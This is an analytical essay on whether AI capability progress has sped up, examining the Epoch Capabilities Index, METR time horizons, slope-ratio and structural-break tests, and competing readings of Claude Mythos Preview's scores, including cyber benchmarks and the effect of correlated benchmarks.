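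The mathematics that Ge and colleagues offer in support has a weakness. They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. But each sigmoid's growth rate, in percentage terms, only ever falls, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. Their simplified version can therefore explain a slowdown but not the faster growth since 2024. (The model that they fitted to the data avoids this problem, because its reasoning part applies only to reasoning models.)

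The full title of *Position*, a version of the paper for the ICML 2026 conference, goes further and states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract makes the more modest claim that existing forecasts are fragile, and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate them.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that the first model released after the paper was far from the paper's curve. Every exponential trend must end eventually, but this doesn't determine when. Without knowledge of a trend's causes, the post suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that is T years old has a T/(T + s) chance of surviving another s years. If AI's rapid progress began seven years ago, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

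But the rule's result depends on which trend it is applied to. The faster rate on the ECI was only about two years old in the spring of 2026, so the rule gives it a 50% chance of ending within two more years. Someone could expect AI to keep improving for years and, without contradiction, doubt that it will keep improving this fast. Ge and colleagues similarly say that a plateau depends on whether there is another advance as large as reasoning, and that judging this requires knowledge of the field.

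### Unequal steps on the vertical axis

Even an analyst who knew every model's true rank could not say whether progress was speeding up without also knowing how far apart the ranks are. Suppose three models come out a year apart and score 130, 140 and 150 on the ECI. At five points per doubling, if the first model has a time horizon of 10 minutes, the others have 40 and 160. Epoch's formula for ARC-AGI gives their scores on that benchmark:

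| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 130 | 140 | 150 | 10, then 10 |
| Time horizon in minutes | 10 | 40 | 160 | 30, then 120 |
| ARC-AGI | 4% | 25% | 72% | 21, then 47 |

Progress is steady on the first scale and accelerates on the other two. If a fourth model scores 160 on the ECI a year later, its ARC-AGI score will be about 95%. That is a gain of only 23 percentage points, so progress on that benchmark will seem to slow down.

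Mathematicians call such a change of scale a monotone transformation. It stretches some parts of the axis and squeezes others but keeps the models in the same order. For any steadily rising series of scores, there is a transformation that makes it accelerate and another that makes it slow down.

Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. The ECI record passed 146.9 in April 2025 and reached 162.5 in June 2026, 14 months later. Anthropic's best models covered the same range in a little over eight months, so Anthropic was faster over that range however the scale is stretched. A claim of acceleration does depend on the scale, because it compares the time progress took over one range with the time it took over the next, and this makes sense only if the two ranges are equally large.

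Neither measure has a natural unit that guarantees this. Minutes are a real unit of time, but nobody knows whether equal gains in ability correspond to equal numbers of minutes, equal numbers of doublings, or neither. Nguyen and Fithian show that doublings do not all represent the same gain in ability. Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are similarly hard for AI models, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so they appear the same size on METR's chart.

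Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After they rescaled these estimates to match METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. The shape of METR's trend therefore doesn't depend much on the assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of task length, at least for tasks within the range of the old suite.

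The distances between ECI scores depend on its link function, the S-shaped formula that turns a model's capability into an expected score on a benchmark. Epoch uses the same basic shape for every benchmark. A critic of both the ECI and METR's time horizon suspects that this helped to create the 2024 bend in the ECI. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate strong models more sharply than the old ones did. If the formula doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will look faster once models reach the new benchmarks. METR's suite has a similar transition, from very short software tasks to longer ones. The two measures could therefore agree about 2024 because they share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration.

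The critic's argument led to two proposed tests. The first refits the index with other link functions to see whether the bend remains. Epoch's April study compared different curves for the index over time but did not vary the index's scale in this way. The second test scores each model only on benchmarks older than the model, so that benchmarks designed with the latest models in mind can't affect the result. This would widen the error bars for the strongest models.

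The critic expects the bend to survive both tests, perhaps a little weakened. That would be only modest evidence that the acceleration is real, because every link function might share the wrong assumption that one shape fits all benchmarks. A failure would be more informative. If the bend disappeared under a link function that fitted the benchmark scores equally well, the scores alone could no longer support the claim that progress sped up in 2024.

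## Telling a faster rate from a one-time jump

A line with one bend in spring 2024 fits the record scores on the ECI better than a straight line. Analysts use the same kind of line to test whether a surprising new model is the start of a faster trend. They pick a breakpoint, fit one slope before it and another after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. This slope ratio is 1 if the rate of progress did not change and 2 if it doubled.

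### What the slope ratio measures

For a score y at time t, with a breakpoint at time τ, the two-piece line is

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until the breakpoint, so the old slope is b. After the breakpoint the slope is b + c, so the ratio of the new slope to the old is 1 + c/b. A ratio suits the ECI because, as Epoch AI notes, only relative changes in the index's slope are meaningful.

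The formula has no term for a jump. If scores rise suddenly and then continue at the old pace, the fit can only represent the rise by making the second piece steeper. Take the invented models whose time horizons doubled every four months until one of them scored twice what the trend predicted. Suppose an analyst puts the breakpoint at the model before it, holds the early line fixed, and recalculates the ratio with each new release:

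| Releases after the breakpoint | Slope ratio after a one-time jump | Slope ratio if the rate doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

On release day the analyst gets a ratio of 2 either way. If it was a jump, the ratio then drifts back towards 1 as more models come out, and if the rate really doubled, it stays at 2. The first ratio after a surprising model is therefore the least informative one. (An analyst can add a separate term for a jump, but it takes two releases after the breakpoint to estimate both the jump and the new slope, and a third to check them.)

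### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the scores

An ordinary significance test for a bend assumes that the analyst fixed the breakpoint in advance. Most analysts instead look at the chart first, or have a program try every date and keep the one that fits best. The chosen date fits well partly by chance, just as the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

If the analyst may put the bend anywhere in the middle 70% of the period, an ordinary 5% test of the best-fitting bend will give a false positive up to 19% of the time. This figure assumes many evenly spaced scores scattered around a straight trend line.

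In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews published a correction that calculates the usual statistic at every candidate date, takes the largest, and compares it with the maximum that would typically occur if nothing had changed. When one coefficient may change at any date in the middle 70% of the data, the 5% threshold rises from about two standard errors to about three. For a bend in a connected line, it rises only to about 2.5 standard errors, because neighbouring breakpoints give almost the same curve.

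The bend that Epoch AI dated to April 2024 passes this stricter test, though with less to spare. If Epoch had named the date in advance, the p-value for the improvement in fit would be about 0.007. Allowing for the search raises it to roughly 0.03. (The records are few and unevenly spaced, so the second figure is approximate.)

Andrews also showed that the search has to stay away from the ends of the data. Near an end, one of the two pieces has so few points that chance alone can give it almost any slope, and the threshold grows without limit as the search approaches the end. Analysts commonly exclude 15% of the data on each side. This is a problem for judging a new AI model, because the suspected change is always at the very end, in the excluded data.

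Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to trends with several breaks. Their procedure tests for one break, then for a second given the first, and so on, with a minimum amount of data required in each piece. This matters for AI because a change in 2026 would be the second break, after one in 2024. An analyst who fits a single bend to scores since 2022 could easily find a ratio near 2 that mostly reflects the 2024 change.

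### Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced a slope-ratio test of its own progress in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. It took the best configuration's AECI score for each of its models and dropped every model that didn't set a new record. It then fitted the two-piece line three times, placing the breakpoint at each of the last three records before Mythos Preview in turn.

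The ratios ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the result, gives the slopes behind the two extremes. The last column of the table shows what the ratios would have been if every earlier model had been exactly on a line rising 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview had jumped 5.8 points above it. (Both of those numbers are from Anthropic's next system card.)

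| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio | Ratio from a one-time jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 1.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | | | between the other two | 1.5 |

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later piece contains only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A line can always pass exactly through the last point, so there is no residual after the break and the data can't show whether the new slope is right. Testing whether the slope changed at Opus 4.6 is the same calculation as testing whether Mythos Preview lies outside the prediction interval of the older models. The ratio of 4.28 therefore contains no more information about a new rate of progress than the statement that one model scored well above the line.

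The slope of such a short piece is also very sensitive to error. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after Opus 4.6, so an error of 1.5 points in the difference between their scores would change the later slope by 9 points a year, more than half the old slope. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* contains such a discrepancy. Its author read a gain of about 8 points from Anthropic's chart, or 48 points a year, but a slope of 67.4 points a year implies a gain of 11 points. The author suspected a misreading of the chart.

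Moving the breakpoint back one model, to Opus 4.5, cuts the ratio from 4.28 to 1.86. A one-time jump with no acceleration would produce almost the same drop, from 3.6 to 1.9, so a jump alone could roughly explain both ratios, even though they look like upper and lower bounds on an acceleration. A jump explains the third breakpoint less well, because it would give a ratio of 1.5 there and Anthropic's was at least 1.86. Either progress had already sped up somewhat in late 2025 or Sonnet 4.5 happened to score a little low.

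Anthropic selected the three breakpoints by a simple rule, which is better than searching for the most impressive one. But it adopted the test with this model, when it already knew the model was unusually strong. The usual 15% rule requires at least two of the nine records to come after the break. That would exclude the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 and barely allow the one at Opus 4.5.

Anthropic ran two kinds of checks. It removed groups of benchmarks and groups of models and found the slope ratio relatively stable. It also went back to each earlier release date, refitted the whole index with only the data available then, and checked whether the new model had looked like a break in the trend. The second check is a good one to run, because a test that finds a break at every release is useless. But Anthropic gives no figures for it, and it could not have been decisive. A new record can be compared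 with a trend line only if there are at least three earlier records, so only five past models qualify. Even if the trend had never changed, Mythos Preview would have had a one-in-six chance of being the largest departure of the six.

The size of the departure is better evidence than its rank. With eight earlier records, a residual of 5.8 points is outside the 95% prediction interval if those records typically missed the trend line by less than about 1.9 points. Records on the public index missed their trend line by 1.1 points. Anthropic's index may be noisier, and Mythos Preview had a wide error bar because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. The company considers its choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have emphasised or hidden the model's strengths. Even so, Mythos Preview was probably above the earlier trend for Anthropic's models.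 It was unclear whether this was a one-time jump or a faster rate, and Anthropic wrote that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models".

Forecasts depend heavily on whether progress has sped up or jumped once. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* applied a speedup of about three, near the middle of Anthropic's range, to time horizons, which had been doubling about every three months. If they doubled every month instead, models would complete tasks that would take a person more than five working years by the end of 2026. The author presented this as a hypothetical and thought that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

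### The models after Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In its system card, the company fitted a single line to the eight records up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above this line and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about one month and five months ahead. (The slope for the same period had been 15.7 in the previous card, so the baseline itself had moved by 13% in nine days, presumably because Anthropic had re-estimated the index or changed the fit.)

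Opus 4.7 is poor evidence about the rate of progress, though some readers took it as a sign that the trend had returned to normal. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, called the model almost exactly on the line and concluded that Mythos Preview had been above trend because of its larger size. That explanation of Mythos Preview may well be right.

A trend through record models describes the best a company can do at a given time. Opus 4.7 scored about 4.5 points lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't change the best score, and Anthropic's own test excludes it. Companies regularly release cheaper or smaller models that trail their best one, whether progress is slow or fast.

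Opus 4.7 also came out too soon to show whether progress had sped up. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled on the day it announced Mythos Preview, that would have added only 0.3 points by the time Opus 4.7 came out. If the rate had doubled in February, when Opus 4.6 came out, it would have added 2.6 points. Opus 4.7's score, 1.0 point above the old line, is compatible with that too, since scores usually scatter by a point or more. The score does count somewhat against the idea that every Anthropic model had suddenly become much better, but telling a one-time jump from a faster rate requires the next record.

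The next record took two months. When Claude Opus 4.8 came out in late May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic describes the two as configurations of the same model, so they are one data point for a trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says that it was not more capable overall than Fable 5. These four releases after Mythos Preview therefore produced at most one new record for the company.

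That record allows a rough test. If Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points had built up steadily since Opus 4.6, and the faster rate had continued, Anthropic's best model would have been 11.8 points above the old line by 9 June, or more than ten months ahead. If the lead had come from a one-time jump, the best model would have stayed about five months ahead. On the public ECI, Fable 5 was only 2.8 months ahead of Anthropic's own line, though given the uncertainty, the lead could have been as long as about six months.

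The comparison is imperfect because the two indices use different benchmarks and because the public line includes models from the spring of 2026, so part of any speedup is already in the baseline. But an error of more than four months seems unlikely, so the steepest reading of Anthropic's test, a lasting rate several times the old one, is hard to defend. A one-time jump and a much milder acceleration both fit the June result reasonably well.

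### The records of autumn 2026

The next records on the public index were GPT-6 Astra's 169 in September and Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in November. Using data from 1 September, Epoch AI published a trend line through 13 records of reasoning models, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record at each later date. For 12 November, the line is at 168.0 and the top of the interval is 174.1. Compared directly with this earlier trend, Fable 5.2 was six points above the line and almost at the top of the interval.

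But the 174 comes from a later edition of the index. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can change even when its own benchmark results have not, and in November Epoch also changed its statistical method. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page that compares several models, shows the effect. In mid-November it listed Opus 4.7 at 157, up from 155.9, and the highest score of any model, presumably Fable 5.2's, at 173.

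A safer method is to measure distances within each edition. In the September data, the trend for 12 November was 12.1 points above Opus 4.7. In the November edition, the best model was 16 points above Opus 4.7. The difference of 3.9 points is how far the new record exceeded the trend. Two other models on the same page give similar answers:

| Reference model | Trend for 12 November above it (September edition) | Best score above it (November edition) | Best score above trend |
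|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.0 | 17 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.4 | 17 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.1 | 16 | 3.9 |

Fable 5.2 was therefore about four points above the line, or a little over three months ahead. This is well inside the 90% interval, which extends six points above the line. Rounding in the November scores could change the result by up to a point. If the new statistical method also stretched the top of the scale, part of the remaining lead is artificial.

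If the five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra was the same in both November sets of scores, Astra was about one and a half points above the line in early September. The lead over the old trend would then have grown from about half a point for Fable 5 in June to one and a half in September and four in November. A faster rate should produce a growing lead. Progress 50% faster since June would have added 1.7 points by early September and 3.0 by mid-November, which is close to what happened.

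This is the best evidence so far on the public index for a second acceleration, but it is weak. It depends on two new records, which a one-time jump in November could also explain, and the June starting date was chosen based on the scores themselves. METR's November study of Anthropic's internal data has the advantage that it doesn't have to wait for public releases.

### How long a faster rate takes to show

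Even a large change in the rate of progress changes scores only slightly at first. The line through the 11 records up to March 2026 rises by 13.4 points a year, or 1.1 points a month. If the rate doubles, scores move above the old line by 1.1 points a month, but the 95% prediction interval extends almost three points above that line.

The table shows how long it takes before a change on 5 March 2026 can be detected from a single new record. The third column gives the wait for a 50% chance of detection, which is reached when the expected score is at the edge of the interval. The fourth column gives the wait for an 80% chance.

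| New rate | Extra points a month | Even chance of detection | Four-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old | 0.3 | 14 months | 25 months |
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 5½ months | 8 months |
| 2 times | 1.1 | 2½ months | 3½ months |
| 3 times | 2.2 | 1 month | 2 months |

An analyst would notice a tripling of the rate almost at once but could miss a 25% increase for two years. Smaller increases take much longer to detect because the prediction interval keeps widening as the old line extends further beyond its data. The 11 records determine the old slope only to within about 12% in either direction, so an increase smaller than that would never reach the edge of the interval.

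These waits are also somewhat optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows when the change began, a record model comes out at the right moment, and the new score is as accurate as the old ones. Using all the records since the change, instead of only the latest, shortens the wait a little.

Ho and colleagues tested detection on simulated data in which model capabilities rise steadily and then accelerate at a known date, such as the start of 2027, while benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. A typical run had 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They estimated every model's capability from the remaining scores, as they would with real data, and fitted a two-piece line to the record models, letting the program choose the breakpoint. They counted a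 detection if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a threshold.

They tested accelerations of two, four and eight times, at several noise levels, with either all models or only a quarter of them speeding up. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling that affected all models within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average at four times the normal noise level as at half the normal level. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

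These detection times resemble the two and a half months in the table, but they are less encouraging than they look. When the researchers ran the method on worlds with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

With so many false alarms, an alarm is weak evidence of acceleration. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only 1/0.38, or 2.6, times as likely when there was an acceleration as when there wasn't. Someone who had given a doubling a 10% chance should raise that to about 23%. Comparing the slope ratio with a fixed threshold ignores how uncertain the ratio is, and a program that can choose its own breakpoint will often find a short, steep segment. Ho and colleagues call their approach fairly ad hoc. They recommend it for flagging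 possible accelerations that deserve a closer look, and suggest borrowing better methods from sequential testing, which accounts for analysts checking again after every release.

The simulation may also understate how long it takes to detect a real acceleration. In the researchers' published formula, random noise affects model capabilities before the acceleration but not after it. If their code works the same way, the simulated trend after the acceleration is less noisy than a real one would be.

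On real data, the same method found a breakpoint in April 2024 and a slope ratio of 1.95. The researchers had set their threshold at 2, so the best-supported acceleration in the history of the index did not count as a detection. A lower threshold would have detected it but also produced even more false alarms.

Climate scientists have had the same argument about global warming. After record temperatures in 2023, many people thought that warming had sped up. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu and colleagues (2024) searched four temperature records for breakpoints and in most of them found no change in the rate of warming since the 1970s. They also calculated that the rate would have had to rise by at least 55% for their test to detect a surge at that point, so a rise of 30 or 40% could have been under way without showing up.

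Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf replied in a 2025 preprint that warming had accelerated significantly. They first estimated and subtracted the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun on temperatures. Reducing the scatter around the trend made the faster warming detectable, and it appeared to have begun around 2015, almost a decade before the test that could not detect it.

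## When measures disagree: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within two months, some people who had looked at the data were calling it a break in the trend, and others a continuation of it. On Anthropic's own index, the AECI, the model was five to seven months ahead of the company's earlier models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the model's hacking ability far exceeded earlier trends. An independent analysis that used some of the same test results put it less than a month ahead.

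Most of these statements can be true at once because they use different trend lines, and some are based on tests of a weaker version of Mythos Preview.

### A reconstructed score on the public index

Epoch AI's table of public scores has no entry for Mythos Preview, so outsiders had to estimate one. *How good is Mythos?* took the results in Anthropic's system card that came from benchmarks Epoch also uses and ran Epoch's published code on them. This gave an ECI of 160.35, about one month ahead of the field's trend line, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead.

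One of those benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. OpenAI had audited part of it and found serious flaws in 82 problems, many of which had tests that rejected correct solutions. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the flawed problems, and it is reasonable to suspect that it had memorised solutions. *How good is Mythos?* therefore replaced this benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, a separate set with fewer known problems, and added a few benchmarks that Epoch leaves out. The estimate rose to 161.5, two months ahead, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months.

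Removing SWE-bench Pro lowers that score by 0.9 points, so this one benchmark accounts for more than a third of the two-month lead. The model may also have memorised some of the benchmark's solutions. Anthropic had an AI judge estimate the probability that the model had memorised each solution, and the median was 42% for SWE-bench Pro and 35% for SWE-bench Verified. Either the training data contained many of the answers or the judge was unreliable. The higher estimate also mixes scores from different sets of benchmarks, because the other models' scores still come from Epoch's original set.

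The shaded bands on the charts in the same analysis show only how uncertain each trend line is. They leave out the scatter of individual models, the measurement error in Mythos Preview's score, and any doubt about the benchmark or the release date.

The line through the 11 ECI records up to March 2026 predicts a score of 158.8 for 7 April, with a 95% prediction interval from 156.0 to 161.6. Both reconstructed scores are inside this interval, though the higher one is only just below the upper limit. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval from 156.7 to 164.2 for the same week, based on a line that includes two later records. So Mythos Preview was not distinguishable from the field's old trend on the public index.

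### The same score against Anthropic's own models

Anthropic's chart and *How good is Mythos?* use different indexes and different models for comparison. Comparing the reconstructed scores with those of Anthropic's earlier models on the public index separates the effects of these two differences. A least-squares line through the nine Claude records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by 14.0 points a year and reaches 155.4 on 7 April.

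| Score for Mythos Preview | Lead over Anthropic's own line | Lead over the field's line |
|---|---|---|
| AECI | 5.1 months | no scores for other companies |
| Public ECI, first estimate (160.35) | 4.2 months | 1 month |
| Public ECI, second estimate (161.5) | 5.2 months | 2 months |

Switching from Anthropic's index to the public one changes the lead by less than a month, while comparing against the whole field instead of only Anthropic's models reduces it by about three months. The first estimate is 4.9 points above Anthropic's trend line, outside a 95% prediction interval that extends 3.7 points each way. The true interval is somewhat wider because a reconstructed score is less accurate than an official one. Mythos Preview probably broke Anthropic's trend but did not clearly break the field's, because Anthropic had been behind the field.

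Todd's best guess was that the indices disagree because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. That may be right, but the table leaves little disagreement for it to explain. Each figure is uncertain by a couple of months, so the benchmarks could still have some effect that the table doesn't show.

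"Six months of progress in two", a common summary of Anthropic's result, also sounds larger than it is. Two of those months were already expected, so if the previous model was exactly on the trend line, the new one would be four months ahead of the trend.

### Converting one index into the other

Another way to place Mythos Preview among other companies' models is to translate its AECI into an ECI:

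1. Find the models that have a score on both indices.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the public score from Anthropic's score.
3. Put Mythos Preview's AECI into the formula.

*How good is Mythos?* did this too and got 161, or 1.6 months ahead of the field. With Anthropic's error bars, which the author read off the chart, the estimate ranged from one month behind to four months ahead.

The conversion assumes that the two indices keep the same relationship for a model stronger than any used to fit the line. Their scores already differed for the strongest earlier model, Opus 4.6, which scored 155.2 on the public index at the time but only about 152.5 on Anthropic's. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Anthropic's index, and the conversion barely changed that score. With the same gap of about 2.7 points as Opus 4.6, its public score would have been nearly 164, about four months ahead of the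 field.

The indices also share little data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, describes an internal index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks and is only sparsely linked to Epoch's public scores. The shared name caused confusion, and Anthropic revised it one day after publishing the card to distinguish its version from the public leaderboard.

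Todd mentions a possible scaling error: Epoch assigns 130 points to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic reportedly assigned them to the October 2024 version, whose public score is 134.3. Such an error can shift or stretch the whole scale. This would distort a chart that placed Anthropic's numbers directly beside Epoch's, but not a conversion that uses a fitted line, because the line's intercept and slope adjust for any uniform shift or stretch. It also wouldn't change how many months ahead of Anthropic's own trend a model is, because stretching the scale multiplies the residual and the slope by the same factor.

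The best-known conversion was a chart by the futurist Ramez Naam, which showed Mythos Preview about on trend. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Naam said he had used a Claude Opus model to match the scales, and at least one score on the chart, for Claude 3 Opus, differed from the public number. Todd first cited outside estimates of this kind as evidence against Anthropic's index, but a commenter pointed out that Naam's chart only converted Anthropic's own scores, and Todd agreed. Marcus relied on the same chart. So two of the most widely read statements that Mythos Preview was on trend were based on the same measurements as the claim that it had broken the trend.

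### Marcus, Naam and Todd on METR's result

Marcus was responding to the alarm that followed METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" in May. He accepted that Mythos Preview was "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors" but objected that METR's chart covers only software tasks and that "50% is a low bar". He thought the fear that the model had outgrown METR's tasks was a distraction, because it still had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95% success.

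These are good reasons not to read the chart as a measure of general intelligence or of reliable work. They don't show whether the model was on trend, because METR applies the same 50% standard to every earlier model. Marcus's point about headroom is more useful here, because an 80% horizon is shorter, so METR's tasks can measure it better. Todd had also named the 80% horizon as a key result to watch.

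AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, calculates how quickly METR's 80% horizons have doubled since late 2024. The doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. A single new point barely moves a fitted line, even when the point is well above it, so this small change doesn't show that the model is on trend. With about eight earlier models spread evenly over the period, the change implies that Mythos Preview was about two months ahead of the old line. Because AISI's figures are rounded, the lead could be anywhere from one to three months. This is close to the estimates from the public ECI.

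Naam's argument in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* is mainly about what will happen next. He wrote in September that he expected "incredibly rapid AI progress" but that "the evidence we have doesn't suggest a sudden explosion". He estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Someone could accept all of this and still think that Mythos Preview was several months above trend.

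By November Naam had also turned against the measures, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and forecasts based on it are "badly misleading about the current capabilities of AI", because data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. This criticism applies equally when a model looks on trend.

Todd was the most tentative. He wrote that Mythos Preview "indeed seems to be ahead of trend on agentic coding" but was "just a single data point". He gave Anthropic's index more weight because he considers coding the skill most likely to start a feedback loop in AI research. That is a sound reason for choosing a measure because it is based on the question being studied rather than on which index gave the more striking result.

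### Cyber results from overlapping data

AISI measures hacking ability with its own time horizon. Its tasks include finding weaknesses in websites and figuring out how a program works without its source code. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. It allows each model 2.5 million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) per task and calculates an 80% horizon.

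In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. In May it reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends", and that it was too early to tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

*How good is Mythos?* used earlier AISI results and two other benchmarks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM and CyberGym. For each benchmark with enough data, it fitted a trend to the logarithm of the odds of success, then refitted it many times to resampled data. In each round, it took the median lead over the trend across the benchmarks. Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Even at the 90th percentile, the leads were 2.6 and 4.8 months.

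In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including those from AISI, Microsoft and CyberGym, into one index. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The two sets of results agree fairly well about GPT-5.5 and badly about Mythos Preview. If the statistical methods were the main cause, the results should differ for both models. A better explanation is that some of the early tests used a weaker version of Mythos Preview. AISI first tested an early checkpoint, a version saved before training was complete, which finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April did so in 6 of 10, and was the first to complete a harder simulation called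 Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. *How good is Mythos?* came out before those later results and cited Cooling Tower as something Mythos Preview could not do.

The analyses also treated nearly solved benchmarks differently. *How good is Mythos?* used CyberGym as its strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on the trend line, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially exhausted. The benchmark's task descriptions don't make clear enough that a model must exploit one particular weakness, and leading models can crash over 95% of the programs when any weakness counts. If unclear instructions cause most of the remaining failures, even a much more capable model would score only slightly higher. Epoch's index also includes newer and harder benchmarks, which can still show large differences between models.

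AISI's own measure has the opposite problem. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so a chart of them may make a large improvement look small. A time horizon has no such ceiling, but its upper limit is unreliable here, as it was with METR's suite. AISI's results are therefore good evidence that both models were above its earlier trends, but they don't reliably show how far above.

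Epoch AI also distinguishes between finding weaknesses in software and writing code that exploits them, and its index mostly measures exploit writing. Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but its advance in finding weaknesses is less certain. In May, 21 organisations that had used the model reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. When the model examined curl, which is heavily checked software, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

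### How much several benchmarks add

Fifteen benchmarks provide fewer than fifteen independent tests of a trend, because many of them require the same skills. A model that is good at one will usually be good at the others. Companies also train for certain kinds of work, especially programming and mathematics, which can raise a group of scores together while leaving other abilities unchanged.

Suppose k benchmarks each estimate how far ahead a model is, with the same standard error σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The standard error of their average is

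σ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

If each of 15 benchmarks has a standard error of 3 months and the errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.8 months. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 2.2 months. An average lead of 3 months would be almost four standard errors if the errors were independent, which would be very strong evidence, but only 1.4 with the correlation. At this correlation, the average of even an unlimited number of benchmarks would be no more precise than the average of two independent ones.

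For this reason, the range for the pooled estimate in *How good is Mythos?* is probably too narrow. If the analysis resamples the data for each benchmark separately, the errors cancel in the median as if they were independent. *How good is Mythos?* fairly describes the pooling as a sanity check rather than a formal meta-analysis.

Published estimates can also share data. Averaging the two cyber estimates would count AISI's, Microsoft's and CyberGym's results twice. METR's November study of Anthropic uses the AECI, as *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out. If the index overstates recent gains, METR's estimate of the speed-up will tend to do the same, even though METR is a separate organisation and examined evidence that outsiders can't see.

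Reporting only the most impressive benchmark is worse than treating related benchmarks as independent. For Mythos Preview, that would be SWE-bench Verified, where it was ten months ahead of trend. The record on that benchmark had barely moved for almost a year, so the trend line was flat and a jump in score translated into a lead of many months. It was also the benchmark with the flawed problems. The model was only about 3 months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, about 1.2 months ahead on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and on trend on OSWorld, which tests computer use. Luck also inflates the largest of several leads, just as it inflates the scores of record-setting models. If a model is exactly on trend and takes ten independent benchmarks, each with a standard error of 3 months, its largest lead will average 4.6 months, or 3.3 months if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

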